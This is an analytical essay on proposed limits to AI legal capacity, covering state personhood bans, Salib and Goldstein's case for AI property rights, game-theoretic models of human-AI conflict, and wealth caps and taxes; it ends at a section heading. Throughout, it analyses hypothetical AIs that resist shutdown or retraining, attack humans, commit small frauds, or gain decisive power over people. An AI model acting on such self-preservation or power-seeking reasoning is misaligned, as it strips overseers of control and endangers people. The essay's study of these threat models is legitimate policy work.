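# Limits on AI Legal Capacity: Allowing Trade Without Allowing Dominance

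## What legal capacity for AI means and why some would grant it

Limits on AI legal capacity are rules, most of them still hypothetical, about what an AI could own, earn, buy or spend if the law let it act in its own name. US law does not allow this today because it treats AI systems as property. Some legal scholars want to change that to make humans safer. They expect some AI systems to have goals that differ from their builders' goals, and they think such a system would have less reason to fight humans if it could trade with them lawfully and keep what it earned. But an AI that keeps its earnings can grow rich, and a rich enough AI might come to overpower everyone else without breaking the law. Any limits would have to keep lawful trade worthwhile for the AI while preventing it from using its wealth to take control.

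### Capacity comes in pieces

Legal personhood is the status of holding legal rights and duties. The vast majority of legal systems recognize two kinds of person, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of superintelligence and legal personality. Natural persons are human beings. Juridical persons are non-human entities, such as companies, to which the law grants certain rights and duties. A company does not have to be conscious to have them.

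Legal capacity is the set of things the law lets an entity do in its own name, such as own property, contract, sue or donate. A legislature can grant or withhold each of these separately. A company can own land, sign contracts and bring lawsuits, but it cannot vote or marry. A child is a legal person from birth and can inherit money, but in most countries an adult must manage the money, the child can back out of most contracts, and the child cannot vote until reaching voting age. American courts enforce a foreign corporation's contracts, although it has no right to free speech under the US Constitution when it operates abroad. That last example comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a Virginia Law Review article by a law professor and a philosopher that makes the main case for giving AI systems some legal capacity.

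*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, builds a theory on this separability. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for each new kind of entity. One precedent comes from maritime law, where courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment, since its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Another, with a different purpose, is the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017 because of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who owe it guardianship. For AI, the paper suggests combinations such as "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that a court could punish the system but the system could not vote.

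Ships are a better precedent for giving AI legal duties than for letting it own property. A court can seize a ship, but a ship has never owned its cargo or chosen what to do with the freight money. Some lawyers doubt that ships are a precedent at all. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, hold that proceedings against a thing really concern the legal relations between humans and that thing. The company is a closer model for an AI with assets, though a company acts through human beings and an AI would not need to. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) attributes an intermediate idea to several writers, a limited legal personality with some capacities and narrowly defined rights and obligations.

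### The default: an AI is property

Under current law an AI belongs to whoever created it, like any other software. The owner may copy, modify, restrict or destroy it, and the courts and the police back the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein explain what this means for trade. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time it can use as it likes. The buyer can take the design and refuse to pay, because the AI has no enforceable contract. If the buyer pays, the owner can take the payment. The owner can also forbid the deal, or promise the AI a share and then break the promise.

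*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that it is still unsettled whether the law should treat an AI as a product, a service, a platform or something else. The answer will affect who pays when an AI causes harm, but it will not give the AI anything of its own.

Four US states have gone further and written the exclusion into statute. Idaho was first, in 2022, with a law denying personhood to AI, environmental entities, inanimate objects and animals. The law predated ChatGPT, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported that North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023. Utah followed in 2024 and Tennessee later. AI Frontiers published a count on September 1, 2026, that found legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states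 since 2022, including these four.

These laws change little in the short run, since an AI has no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing an AI as a person. Judges in a common law system develop the law through their decisions, so a court might one day have done this without waiting for the legislature. In the four states, anyone who wants to grant an AI even a narrow capacity, such as holding a bank account, would now probably have to persuade the legislature to amend the statute.

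Newer bills are longer and deal with AI alone. The most detailed is Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. According to the official summary for Ohio legislators, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill would declare every AI system nonsentient and deny it any form of legal personhood. An AI could not marry a human or another AI, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. It also could not own, control or hold title to any property, and the law would attribute all assets associated with it to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

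The Ohio bill would also prevent an AI from bearing liability. The user or owner would be responsible for harm, as would the developer or manufacturer if a defect caused it. A company could not escape liability by labeling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". A parent company would be liable for a subsidiary that had been deliberately underfunded to avoid paying damages. Claggett has given two reasons for these rules, according to News From The States: only humans are made in the image of God, and courts should punish the human who did wrong and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". In August 2026, the Ohio Legislature's page for the bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, still showed it in a House committee.

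Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored a 2026 bill in Oklahoma, says an AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law to confirm that an AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The proposal is meant to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility merely because they used AI to carry out the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

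AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws do not settle whether non-persons may run a corporation. This gap matters a good deal for the question of wealth because a corporation is already a legal person, so an AI that directed one could use property it did not own. Ohio's bill would close the gap by barring AI from holding office in a company, which a law that only denies personhood would not do. The term "AI-held assets" therefore has to cover both property in an AI's own name and property legally owned by an entity run for the AI's own ends. It excludes property that an AI only manages for a human owner, such as a pension fund.

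### The case for private law rights

Private law rights are the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. Salib and Goldstein would give all three to certain AI systems. Their argument starts from a conflict they expect if AIs lack these rights. An AI company earns nothing from a system that spends its time on its own goals, so the company will switch it off or retrain it. A capable system can foresee this and so has a reason to resist. If it does, the government will step in to help the company. In Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic model, each party does best by permanently disabling the other first. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

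The argument concerns "moderate-power" AI, a system that humans cannot easily control but that would still suffer heavy losses in a conflict. Weaker systems pose no great danger with or without rights, and a system strong enough to win without losses would have no need to bargain.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy begins with small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine, which a court can enforce. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace. A grand agreement between humans and AI not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. The remedy also includes property rights, because an AI gains nothing from a contract if others can seize the proceeds, and the right to sue for harm, because a buyer who may lawfully destroy the seller can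 use threats instead of bargaining.

The evidence that trade reduces conflict comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about trade with an AI that can copy itself and may quickly become more capable, since no party to those conflicts could do either.

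This argument does not depend on whether an AI can suffer. Other scholars have proposed rights for AI on grounds of welfare, such as a right not to be deleted, but Salib and Goldstein reject that basis. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it, whereas anyone can observe how an AI behaves. A right against deletion also burdens humans about as much as it benefits the AI, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that humans would honor it for long. The treatment of animals in factory farms gives little reason to expect people to grant burdensome rights out of generosity. If AI systems did turn out to have welfare, private law rights would probably serve it. Not everyone who worries about AI accepts the argument. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for frontier AI systems both unjustified and disastrous.

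Even the advocates want only partial legal capacity for AI. They take no firm position on political rights, and note that immigrants and foreign companies have secure contracts and property without being able to vote. They would deny an AI three other rights outright: the right to improve itself, because a sudden jump in ability could upset the balance on which peace depends; the right to reproduce, because software is so easy to copy that AI systems could soon outnumber people; and a broad right to privacy, because humans must be able to judge how strong an AI has become.

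### Why obedience to the law is not enough

Building AI systems that obey the law might make all this safe, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose doing so. Their main worry is an AI agent that commits crimes because its human principal tells it to, especially inside a government, where obedient agents could carry out unlawful orders that human officials would resist. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as a human's, and to require developers in high-stakes settings to design agents that refuse illegal acts. Current models can read statutes and cases for themselves, so an agent could follow the law as it stands, without programmers having to translate a few rules into code as earlier writers imagined.

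This proposal is separate from the case for private law rights, and a legislature could adopt both. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes it as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that the AI has duties but not the full rights of a person. The AI would comply because it was designed to, while Salib and Goldstein want an AI to comply because it has money and freedom to lose. Salib also contributed to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

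Suppose it did adopt both and the design worked perfectly. The AI would never steal, defraud or hack, but it could still work day and night, sell its services, invest the profits and rent more computing power to earn more. Getting rich is legal, and most countries set no limit on wealth. The AI could use the money to buy data centers, land, shares in other firms or a newspaper, as companies may today. If it could also fund lobbyists and campaigns, it could help rewrite the laws it obeys, and its obedience would protect people less if those laws became weaker.

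Salib and Goldstein accept that the danger is real. An AI could spend its earnings on data, computing power and research that make it more capable, or on weapons and influence, and either might give it decisive power, enough to disempower humans with little loss or risk to itself. They still expect rights to lower the total risk. They argue that rights do harm only if they take an AI all the way from moderate power to a level at which it would lose almost nothing by fighting and no longer benefit from trade. They also think that, without rights, conflict with a moderate-power AI is practically certain, so even delaying it would be a gain. A reader who finds this forecast too pessimistic has more reason to worry about AI wealth. Limits on legal capacity can block only lawful routes to wealth and political power, and AI Frontiers, which raises the same worry, notes that a sufficiently powerful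 AI might gain both without any legal status.

Five kinds of limit might let AI systems trade without letting them become dominant. A wealth cap would limit the assets one owner may hold, either to a fixed sum or to a share of the economy. Old restrictions on churches and corporations offer models for it. Progressive taxes would take a larger share from an AI as its assets grew, much as income taxes do with people. A closed asset is a kind of property that an AI may not own or control, or may only with a license. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) suggests that the law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons, and AI Frontiers mentions a ban on access to bank accounts or the stock market. Bans on political spending would keep AI money out of campaigns and lobbying, and Salib and Goldstein have proposed that AI systems have a duty not to invest in political influence. A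 sunset clause, which legislatures commonly attach to laws they want to try out, would make an AI's rights lapse on a set date unless renewed.

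## Two conditions every design must meet

Any plan to give AI systems limited private law rights has to meet two conditions. The participation condition requires that an AI expect more from lawful trade under the limits than from conflict or unlawful gain. The dominance condition requires that no AI, or group of AIs acting together, be able to reach decisive power by lawful means. A law that barred AI systems from owning anything would do well on dominance but fail on participation, while a law with no limits would probably do the reverse.

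The participation condition depends on what the AI expects when it chooses. A generous law does not meet the condition if the AI expects the legislature to repeal it next year. The condition covers both war and fraud, such as hiding income or stealing from an account. A design that makes war far too risky for an AI may still leave fraud profitable.

The dominance condition concerns what an AI could do, regardless of what it would prefer to do. Salib and Goldstein use a looser standard, under which it matters little whether an AI could defeat humans as long as it gains more by continuing to trade. The stricter standard is safer because an AI's reason to trade can disappear, and by then no court could take away its power to defeat humans.

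### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Salib and Goldstein model a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", although each side would contain many actors. Without AI rights, each player can either attack, which means trying to disable the other side for good, or ignore the other side and pursue its own goals. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

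Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against an attacker, attacking earns 1,000 instead of nothing, and against a peaceful opponent it earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which follows from three assumptions: the winner gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, and striking first is better than defending.

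A right not to be deleted or retrained does not reliably solve the problem. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 points to make obedience better for the AI than rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 to make the arrangement better for themselves than leaving the AI alone. They can do both if a successful attack is worth 5,000 points, but not if it is worth 3,999.

Trade creates value instead of moving it from one side to the other, but it needs contract law. In a single sale without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and does not pay gets 5 points and the seller gets nothing. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma. A court that makes the cheater pay damages cuts the reward for cheating to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain. Filan (2025) suggested in *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that reputation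 might also make people keep their bargains. Salib thought reputation worked well in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but less well among strangers in a large economy.

A sale is worth 3 points to each side, and an attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. Because both sides can trade again after a sale, each can earn 5,001 points over 1,667 sales, more than any attack could bring.

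| Game | Both attack | One side attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 3,000 each |
| Repeated contracts | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 3 each per round, and more than 5,000 each in the long run |

The new game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either could catch a hare alone. Contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because the game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its move alone. The AI does best to trade if it expects humans to trade, but if it expects them to attack, it does best to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

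Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to choose peace because it is worth so much more to them. The size of that difference matters for any limit on AI wealth. Suppose each side makes a single choice between attacking now and trading permanently, and lasting trade is worth V points. A player who thinks the other side will trade with probability q should trade if qV is greater than 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). This means q must be above about 17% when V is 10,000, 50% when V is 6,000, and 99.9% when V is 5,001.

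Taxes and caps lower V for the AI. A limit that left trade only slightly better than attack would meet the participation condition, but a small doubt about human intentions could still lead the AI to attack, so designers need to leave a margin. Salib and Goldstein would reduce the doubt by granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be a costly signal that humans intended to trade.

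### How heavy a levy trade can bear

The appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety* works through the game again with smaller numbers. Each side earns 4 points per round of trade. An attack ends the game, earning the attacker 10 points if the other side is peaceful. If both sides attack, each gets 2. Two rounds of trade earn only 8 points, so attacking a peaceful opponent is still better, but three rounds earn 12, which is more than the attack would.

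These payoffs can illustrate how heavily a government could tax an AI before the AI stopped trading, although Salib and Goldstein do not use them this way. Suppose the law takes a share t of everything the AI gains. Over n rounds, trade stays ahead of attack only if

4n(1 − t) > 10.

Over three rounds, trade is the better choice only if the levy t is under 1/6, and over ten rounds only if t is under 3/4. Over a hundred rounds, trade is still better even with a levy of 97%. The payoffs are invented, so these figures shouldn't be read as tax rates. But they show that an AI that expects a long future of trade can bear a much heavier levy than one that expects the arrangement to collapse soon.

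The calculation assumes that an attacker loses everything it has already earned. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack sets the attacker's total payoff at 10, regardless of earlier gains. The appendix shows this with a case in which both sides break their contract in the first round. Each earns 1 point, and both then do best to end the game. Their final payoff is 2 each, but it would be 3 if they kept the first point.

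This is a fair assumption if war would destroy the AI's savings or let humans seize them. It is less fair if the AI has already used its gains. For example, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it spent last year's earnings on computing time, a later war would not undo the discoveries it made.

If past gains are safe, only future trade can deter an attack. With r rounds left, 4r(1 − t) must be greater than 10, and this must hold at every point in the game. Even without a levy, an AI in a ten-round game would attack once two rounds remained, because those rounds would bring only 8 points. Humans could foresee this and attack first, and the AI could foresee that. Salib and Goldstein avoid the problem by assuming that the game has no fixed last round, but a known expiry date would undermine that assumption. If each round had a 90% chance of leading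 to another, the AI could always expect ten more rounds, counting the current one, and the limit on the levy would stay at 3/4.

A government that wants AI savings to help keep the peace should therefore make sure an AI would lose its savings if it attacked. Money in a domestic bank account serves this purpose better than money the AI has already spent, because a court can freeze the account.

### The floor under an AI's share

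The appendix also fixes the reward for attacking at 10 points however rich the AI becomes, though a rich AI could probably fight better than a poor one. Salib and Goldstein give a second example, adapted from the political economist Christopher Blattman's work on human wars, that can account for this difference.

Humans and an AI are competing for a fixed stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect half of 80%, or 40%, from going to war. Peace preserves the other 20%, so any split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

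The same reasoning works for other odds. If the AI would win with probability p, and war would destroy a share c of the resources, the AI expects p(1 − c) from war. A peaceful settlement must leave it at least that much. Humans expect (1 − p)(1 − c) from war, so they would concede at most p(1 − c) + c to the AI. The room for a bargain always equals c, the share that war would destroy.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least the AI would accept | Most humans would concede |
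|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 92% |
| 90% | 5% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

If an AI can spend its wealth to improve its chance of winning a war, more wealth also raises the share of resources it needs to prefer peace. Suppose an AI with no wealth would have a 10% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the world's resources. If each percentage point of resources it owned added half a point to its chance of winning, it would prefer peace once it held a little over 13%. If each point added a full point, it would need 40%. If each point added 1.25 points or more, the share it needed would exceed the share it held until it was certain to win.

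These numbers are made up, but they show why it matters what an AI's wealth can buy. A safe design must leave the AI a share above the floor of p(1 − c) but below the level that would give it decisive power. If a share below the floor is already enough for decisive power, no such design exists. A wealth cap would limit the share directly. Barring the AI from owning certain assets would weaken the link between its wealth and its chance of winning. This would keep the floor low and let the AI own more without becoming dangerous.

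Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real AI, and the two sides could estimate them differently. The floor depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to win. An overconfident AI would demand more than its strength justified, and humans who underestimated it would offer too little. Historians have often blamed wars on such misjudgments, which are also a large part of Salib and Goldstein's case against broad privacy for AI.

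The example also leaves out growth. If peaceful trade doubled the total, 20% of the new total would be worth as much to the AI as 40% of the old one, so a tighter cap could still satisfy the AI. But this works only for growth that a war would prevent, since an AI might hope to capture existing factories intact.

Humans also have a floor, and it falls as the AI's chances improve. At even odds they expect 40% from a war. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, they expect 8%. Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while the odds were still even. Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade can overcome it. A credible limit on AI power would help, because humans would have less to fear from waiting and less reason to strike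 first, so the dominance condition protects the AI as well.

The formula also helps explain the three levels of power that Salib and Goldstein distinguish. A low-power AI, such as GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once, has a p close to zero and almost nothing to bargain with. A high-power AI has a p close to 1 and a c close to zero, so it would accept only a deal that gave it nearly everything. Moderate-power systems cover the broad range in between, from some way below human ability to some way above it. Salib told Filan that such a system might win a war and still lose more in the fighting than it gained, so victory alone is not enough to make war attractive to it.

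Salib and Goldstein count even a vastly superhuman AI as moderate-power if it still has reason to trade with humans. Under the dominance condition, that AI would already be too strong if it could defeat humans with little loss to itself.

Humans can also lower the floor by making war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest better defenses, a shutdown system that works at least some of the time, and a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack. Losing those chips would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, because most human computing runs on ordinary hardware. If such measures raised the share of resources that war destroys from 20% to 40%, an AI with even odds of winning would accept as little as 30%, instead of 40%. The obvious danger is that the chip device might go off by mistake.

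### What humans would still have to sell

All of this assumes humans have something to offer. An AI could trade for resources at first, since humans own nearly all of them, but that trade would end once the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, humans would have to sell their work.

Salib and Goldstein think people could still trade with AI systems even if the systems became better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. In the same way, an AI searching for prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because every hour of computing it spent steering repair robots would be an hour taken from its search.

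The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it is not short of time as a lawyer is. It may be short of chips, which people do not need to live, so hiring people would free chips for other work. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a powerful AI would end the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, and then be limited by chips instead.

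Comparative advantage shows that some trade can benefit both humans and AI systems, but it does not guarantee humans a good wage. The human share of the benefit might be too small to live on, and jobs could disappear faster than people can retrain. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law might forbid AI systems from improving at certain tasks that humans still do better. This would preserve some trade but give up whatever an improved AI could have done.

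The prime-hunting AI keeps hiring people because there are infinitely many primes, so it always has more valuable work to do. This unlimited goal creates a less obvious problem, because it would also give the AI a reason to resist any cap on its wealth. An AI with modest goals would be easier to limit, but it would have little reason to keep trading once it had met those goals.

In *48*, a later episode of the same podcast, Filan (2026) interviewed Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize, whose case for AI property rights does not depend on human labor. Assadi imagines humans living on income from land and shares while AI systems do all the work. He argues that the AI systems would leave human property alone because seizing it would make every other owner feel unsafe. He compares this to Alaska, where he estimates that property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could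 amend the Constitution and take it, but they do not, partly because people elsewhere would wonder whether they were next.

Filan objected that AI systems could take property only from owners who produce nothing. Assadi replied that today's productive AI will eventually be obsolete and will want to keep its savings. A weaker AI that helped to rob unproductive humans would set a precedent for losing its own property later. This reply requires AI progress to continue and older systems to fall behind. If owners could upgrade every AI indefinitely, none would need to fear obsolescence, although Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too.

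Assadi's argument would be a useful second line of defense if human labor lost its value, but limits on AI wealth might weaken it. The argument works best if everyone sees property as a single system, in which an attack on one owner threatens the rest. A cap or tax that applied only to AI would legally divide owners into two classes, and AI systems might come to see human property as separate from their own. A limit on all large fortunes would avoid this.

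### Whether the AI is patient and what it wants

Salib and Goldstein's result also requires the AI to care about gains far in the future. Their main model treats a sale years from now as worth as much as a sale today. If the AI discounts later gains too steeply, trade can't win over any number of rounds, although they say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds are needed. Suppose each sale is worth 3 points and the AI values each round 0.06% less than the one before. An endless series of sales is then worth 5,000 points today, exactly the reward for attacking, so an AI that discounted later sales any more steeply would attack.

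With one sale a day, as Salib described the game to Filan, this limit is a discount of about 20% a year. A 50% tax would lower the limit to about 10%. The figures again depend on invented payoffs, but a heavy tax clearly requires a more patient AI. Whatever its temperament, an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months, or a new government to cancel its rights, has good reason to discount the future heavily.

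The AI's goals must also be ones that money can help it achieve. Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein do not assume an AI that wants the exact opposite of what humans want. Money would help an AI that needs computing power for its own research, but it would do little for one that wanted to govern a country or to stop humans from ever building a rival. Each asset that the law bars AI systems from buying narrows the range of goals they can achieve through lawful trade. A ban on buying weapons would not deprive most AI systems of anything they need for ordinary purposes, but a ban on buying computing power might remove the main thing they would trade for.

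### When an AI would trade and when it would seize

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) examines what happens when an AI is too strong to punish. The paper begins with a weaker AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. If it steals, humans can punish it or do nothing.

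The AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment for stealing it, and humans will punish theft only if doing so costs them less than the theft. An AI could therefore grow rich through many minor thefts or tax evasions, which a government might ignore because each one costs more to pursue than it is worth. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how far a violation helped the AI toward ungovernable power, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Severe penalties would help deter these small violations if the authorities were willing to impose them.

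Thompson then supposes that humans can no longer punish the AI. If the AI can repeatedly take what it wants, it never trades in the long run, because it gives up less by taking than by trading. But it may not take everything. If humans can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less so that people stay. If there is no rival, a patient AI will tax humans at a rate that leaves them a reason to keep producing.

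Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything today, s what it gets in each later period from people who have little reason to produce, and T what it gets in each period from a steady tax. If δ is the value the AI places today on a unit of gain in the next period, it chooses the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if seizure brings 10 units now and 1 in each later period, while a tax brings 4 in every period, the AI will tax humans if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

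Even an AI with only one chance to take zinc might pay for it. Humans could produce only what they needed for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, and the AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI cares little about the future.

This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would necessarily destroy humanity, but a poor reason to relax the dominance condition. An AI that taxes people has already escaped human law, and people keep only what it finds useful to leave them. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and finds that a patient AI would feed and educate its slaves if this increased their output. The argument also requires that human output be worth taking. An AI that could mine zinc more cheaply by itself would have no reason to tax miners, and their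 refusal to work would be no threat. Thompson's model therefore also depends on comparative advantage, and it offers little extra protection if human labor becomes worthless.

Thompson also identifies a conflict with another approach to safety. Some researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Such systems might be less likely to accumulate wealth for decades, which would help meet the dominance condition. But they would care less about future trade, and a powerful one might immediately seize what it could.

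The inequality also applies to a human government deciding whether to confiscate AI wealth. It can collect a steady levy, or take everything once and find that AI systems stop producing for it. Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic about this choice, since few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless. But AI systems might come to own a much larger part of the economy than foreign companies do, and a government facing a debt crisis might not be patient. Before choosing trade, an AI would have to consider both the current levy and how easily a future legislature could raise it.

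## Wealth caps and progressive taxes on AI-held assets

A wealth cap is a 100% tax on everything an owner holds above a threshold. A progressive tax also takes a larger percentage of a larger fortune, but leaves the owner part of every extra dollar. A cap is therefore the steepest possible tax schedule. A steeper schedule slows the growth of an AI's fortune and reduces what the AI gains from lawful trade.

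No one appears to have worked out a proposal for a cap on AI-held wealth. The idea comes from older laws on churches, companies and foundations. More has been written about taxes, though mostly with other aims. Salib and Goldstein discuss taxes in one sentence of *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a Windfall Trust newsletter post. Responding to the worry that AI rights would shift wealth from humans to AI, they say governments could tax and redistribute large fortunes, whoever holds them. They don't propose a rate or threshold.

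*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models a tax on capital that an AI owns outright, but the rate is flat and the tax is meant to raise revenue. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) favors a highly progressive tax on capital once machines can do all work, but the humans who own the machines would pay it. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) would tax an AI program's income at a rate that depends on the harm the program causes.

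| Proposal | Who pays | What the tax falls on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust post | Any large owner, human or AI | Wealth | Not given |
| Korinek and Lockwood | An AI that owns capital | Capital | Flat, about 4% a year |
| Trammell and Patel | Human owners of capital | Capital | Progressive |
| Avi-Yonah | An AI program in its own corporate shell | Income | Varies with harm |

### How fast an AI's share would grow

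Suppose an AI reinvests its earnings, so that its wealth grows by r a year, while the total wealth of the economy grows by g. At the end of each year the government takes a fraction τ of what the AI owns. The AI then has (1 + r)(1 − τ) times what it had a year earlier, and the economy has 1 + g times. The AI's share stops rising when

τ ≥ 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r).

The table applies this to four cases. The last two columns give the time an AI would need to go from 0.1% of all wealth to half of it.

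| AI's return (r) | Growth of the economy (g) | Tax that holds the share steady | Years to reach half, untaxed | Years to reach half, with a 4% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6.4% | 95 | 249 |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 47 | 67 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 22 | 25 |
| 100% | 10% | 45% | 10 | 11 |

The AI's current share does not appear in the formula, so the same tax rate would hold an AI at 0.1% of the economy or at 30%. A government that waits would need just as high a rate and would be imposing it on a far richer AI.

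The calculation assumes that the economy grows at g however rich the AI becomes, although the growth of a very rich AI's wealth would raise the total. If g is instead the growth rate of everyone else's wealth, the AI needs about 52 years in the second case and just under 12 in the last. The correction is small because the AI is a minor owner for most of that time.

A more serious doubt is whether r would stay above g for decades. When a reader on the LessWrong forum asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied by pointing to cost disease. As factories became more productive in the 20th century, manufactured goods got cheaper and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy. If the same happened to AI output, the returns on AI-held wealth would fall as that wealth grew.

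Trammell and Patel agree that this kind of correction worked in the past. Extra capital was of limited use without workers to operate it, so accumulating it lowered returns and raised wages. They expect the correction to fail once machines can replace labor entirely, because robots stay useful however many there are. After that, the largest fortunes would belong to whoever started rich, saved most and invested for long-run growth. They also expect large fortunes to earn higher returns than small ones, as the biggest American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. In that case, even a tax meant only to keep wealth shares stable would have to be progressive.

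An AI could fit this description of a winning investor better than any human family, because human fortunes shrink when heirs squander them and an AI need not have heirs. So a high r is plausible under full automation, but much less plausible while human labor remains a bottleneck.

A real schedule would exempt small holdings and tax only the part above a threshold. If the rate is high enough, the AI's share would then settle somewhere above the threshold. With a return of 20% and growth of 5%, the share settles at a little over five times the threshold when the excess is taxed at 15%, 2.3 times at 20%, and 1.2 times at 50%. At a rate of 12.5% or less, the share never stops rising.

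These results depend heavily on the return. If an AI that earned 20% learned to earn 100%, and growth rose to 10%, the 20% rate would no longer stop its share from rising, and the 50% rate would stop the rise only at 5.5 times the threshold. Setting a tax schedule therefore requires a legislature to predict how well AI systems will invest, and the prediction could prove wrong within a few years. A cap works at any return, and a tax could come close to this if its rate went up automatically in every year that the AI's share rose.

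### Why a tax for revenue would not contain an AI

In the model that Korinek and Lockwood use, an AI owns all the capital in the economy and spends part of its output on goals of its own. Humans own nothing and live on the tax. The government must decide how much of the AI's capital to take each year, since whatever it takes now will not grow. The best rate for humans is 1 − β, where β is the value people place today on a unit of satisfaction next year. A common estimate of β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4%. More patient societies would tax less so that more capital could grow.

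The 4% figure depends on an assumption about how people value consumption. If they care more about keeping consumption even from year to year, and AI capital returns 20%, the rate rises to about 11%. Both rates are below the 12.5% that would hold an AI's share steady at that return when the economy grows by 5%. Under the 4% tax, the AI's capital would still grow by about 15% a year.

This is not an error, because they set out to raise money for humans, not to limit an AI. But their model begins with an AI that owns everything and still pays its taxes. By then the dominance condition has failed, and nothing in the model explains why the AI would keep paying. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say that a tax on AI accumulation may become desirable in the longer term. A tax meant to prevent dominance would have to start much earlier, when it would raise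 very little.

### Fixed sums and shares of the economy

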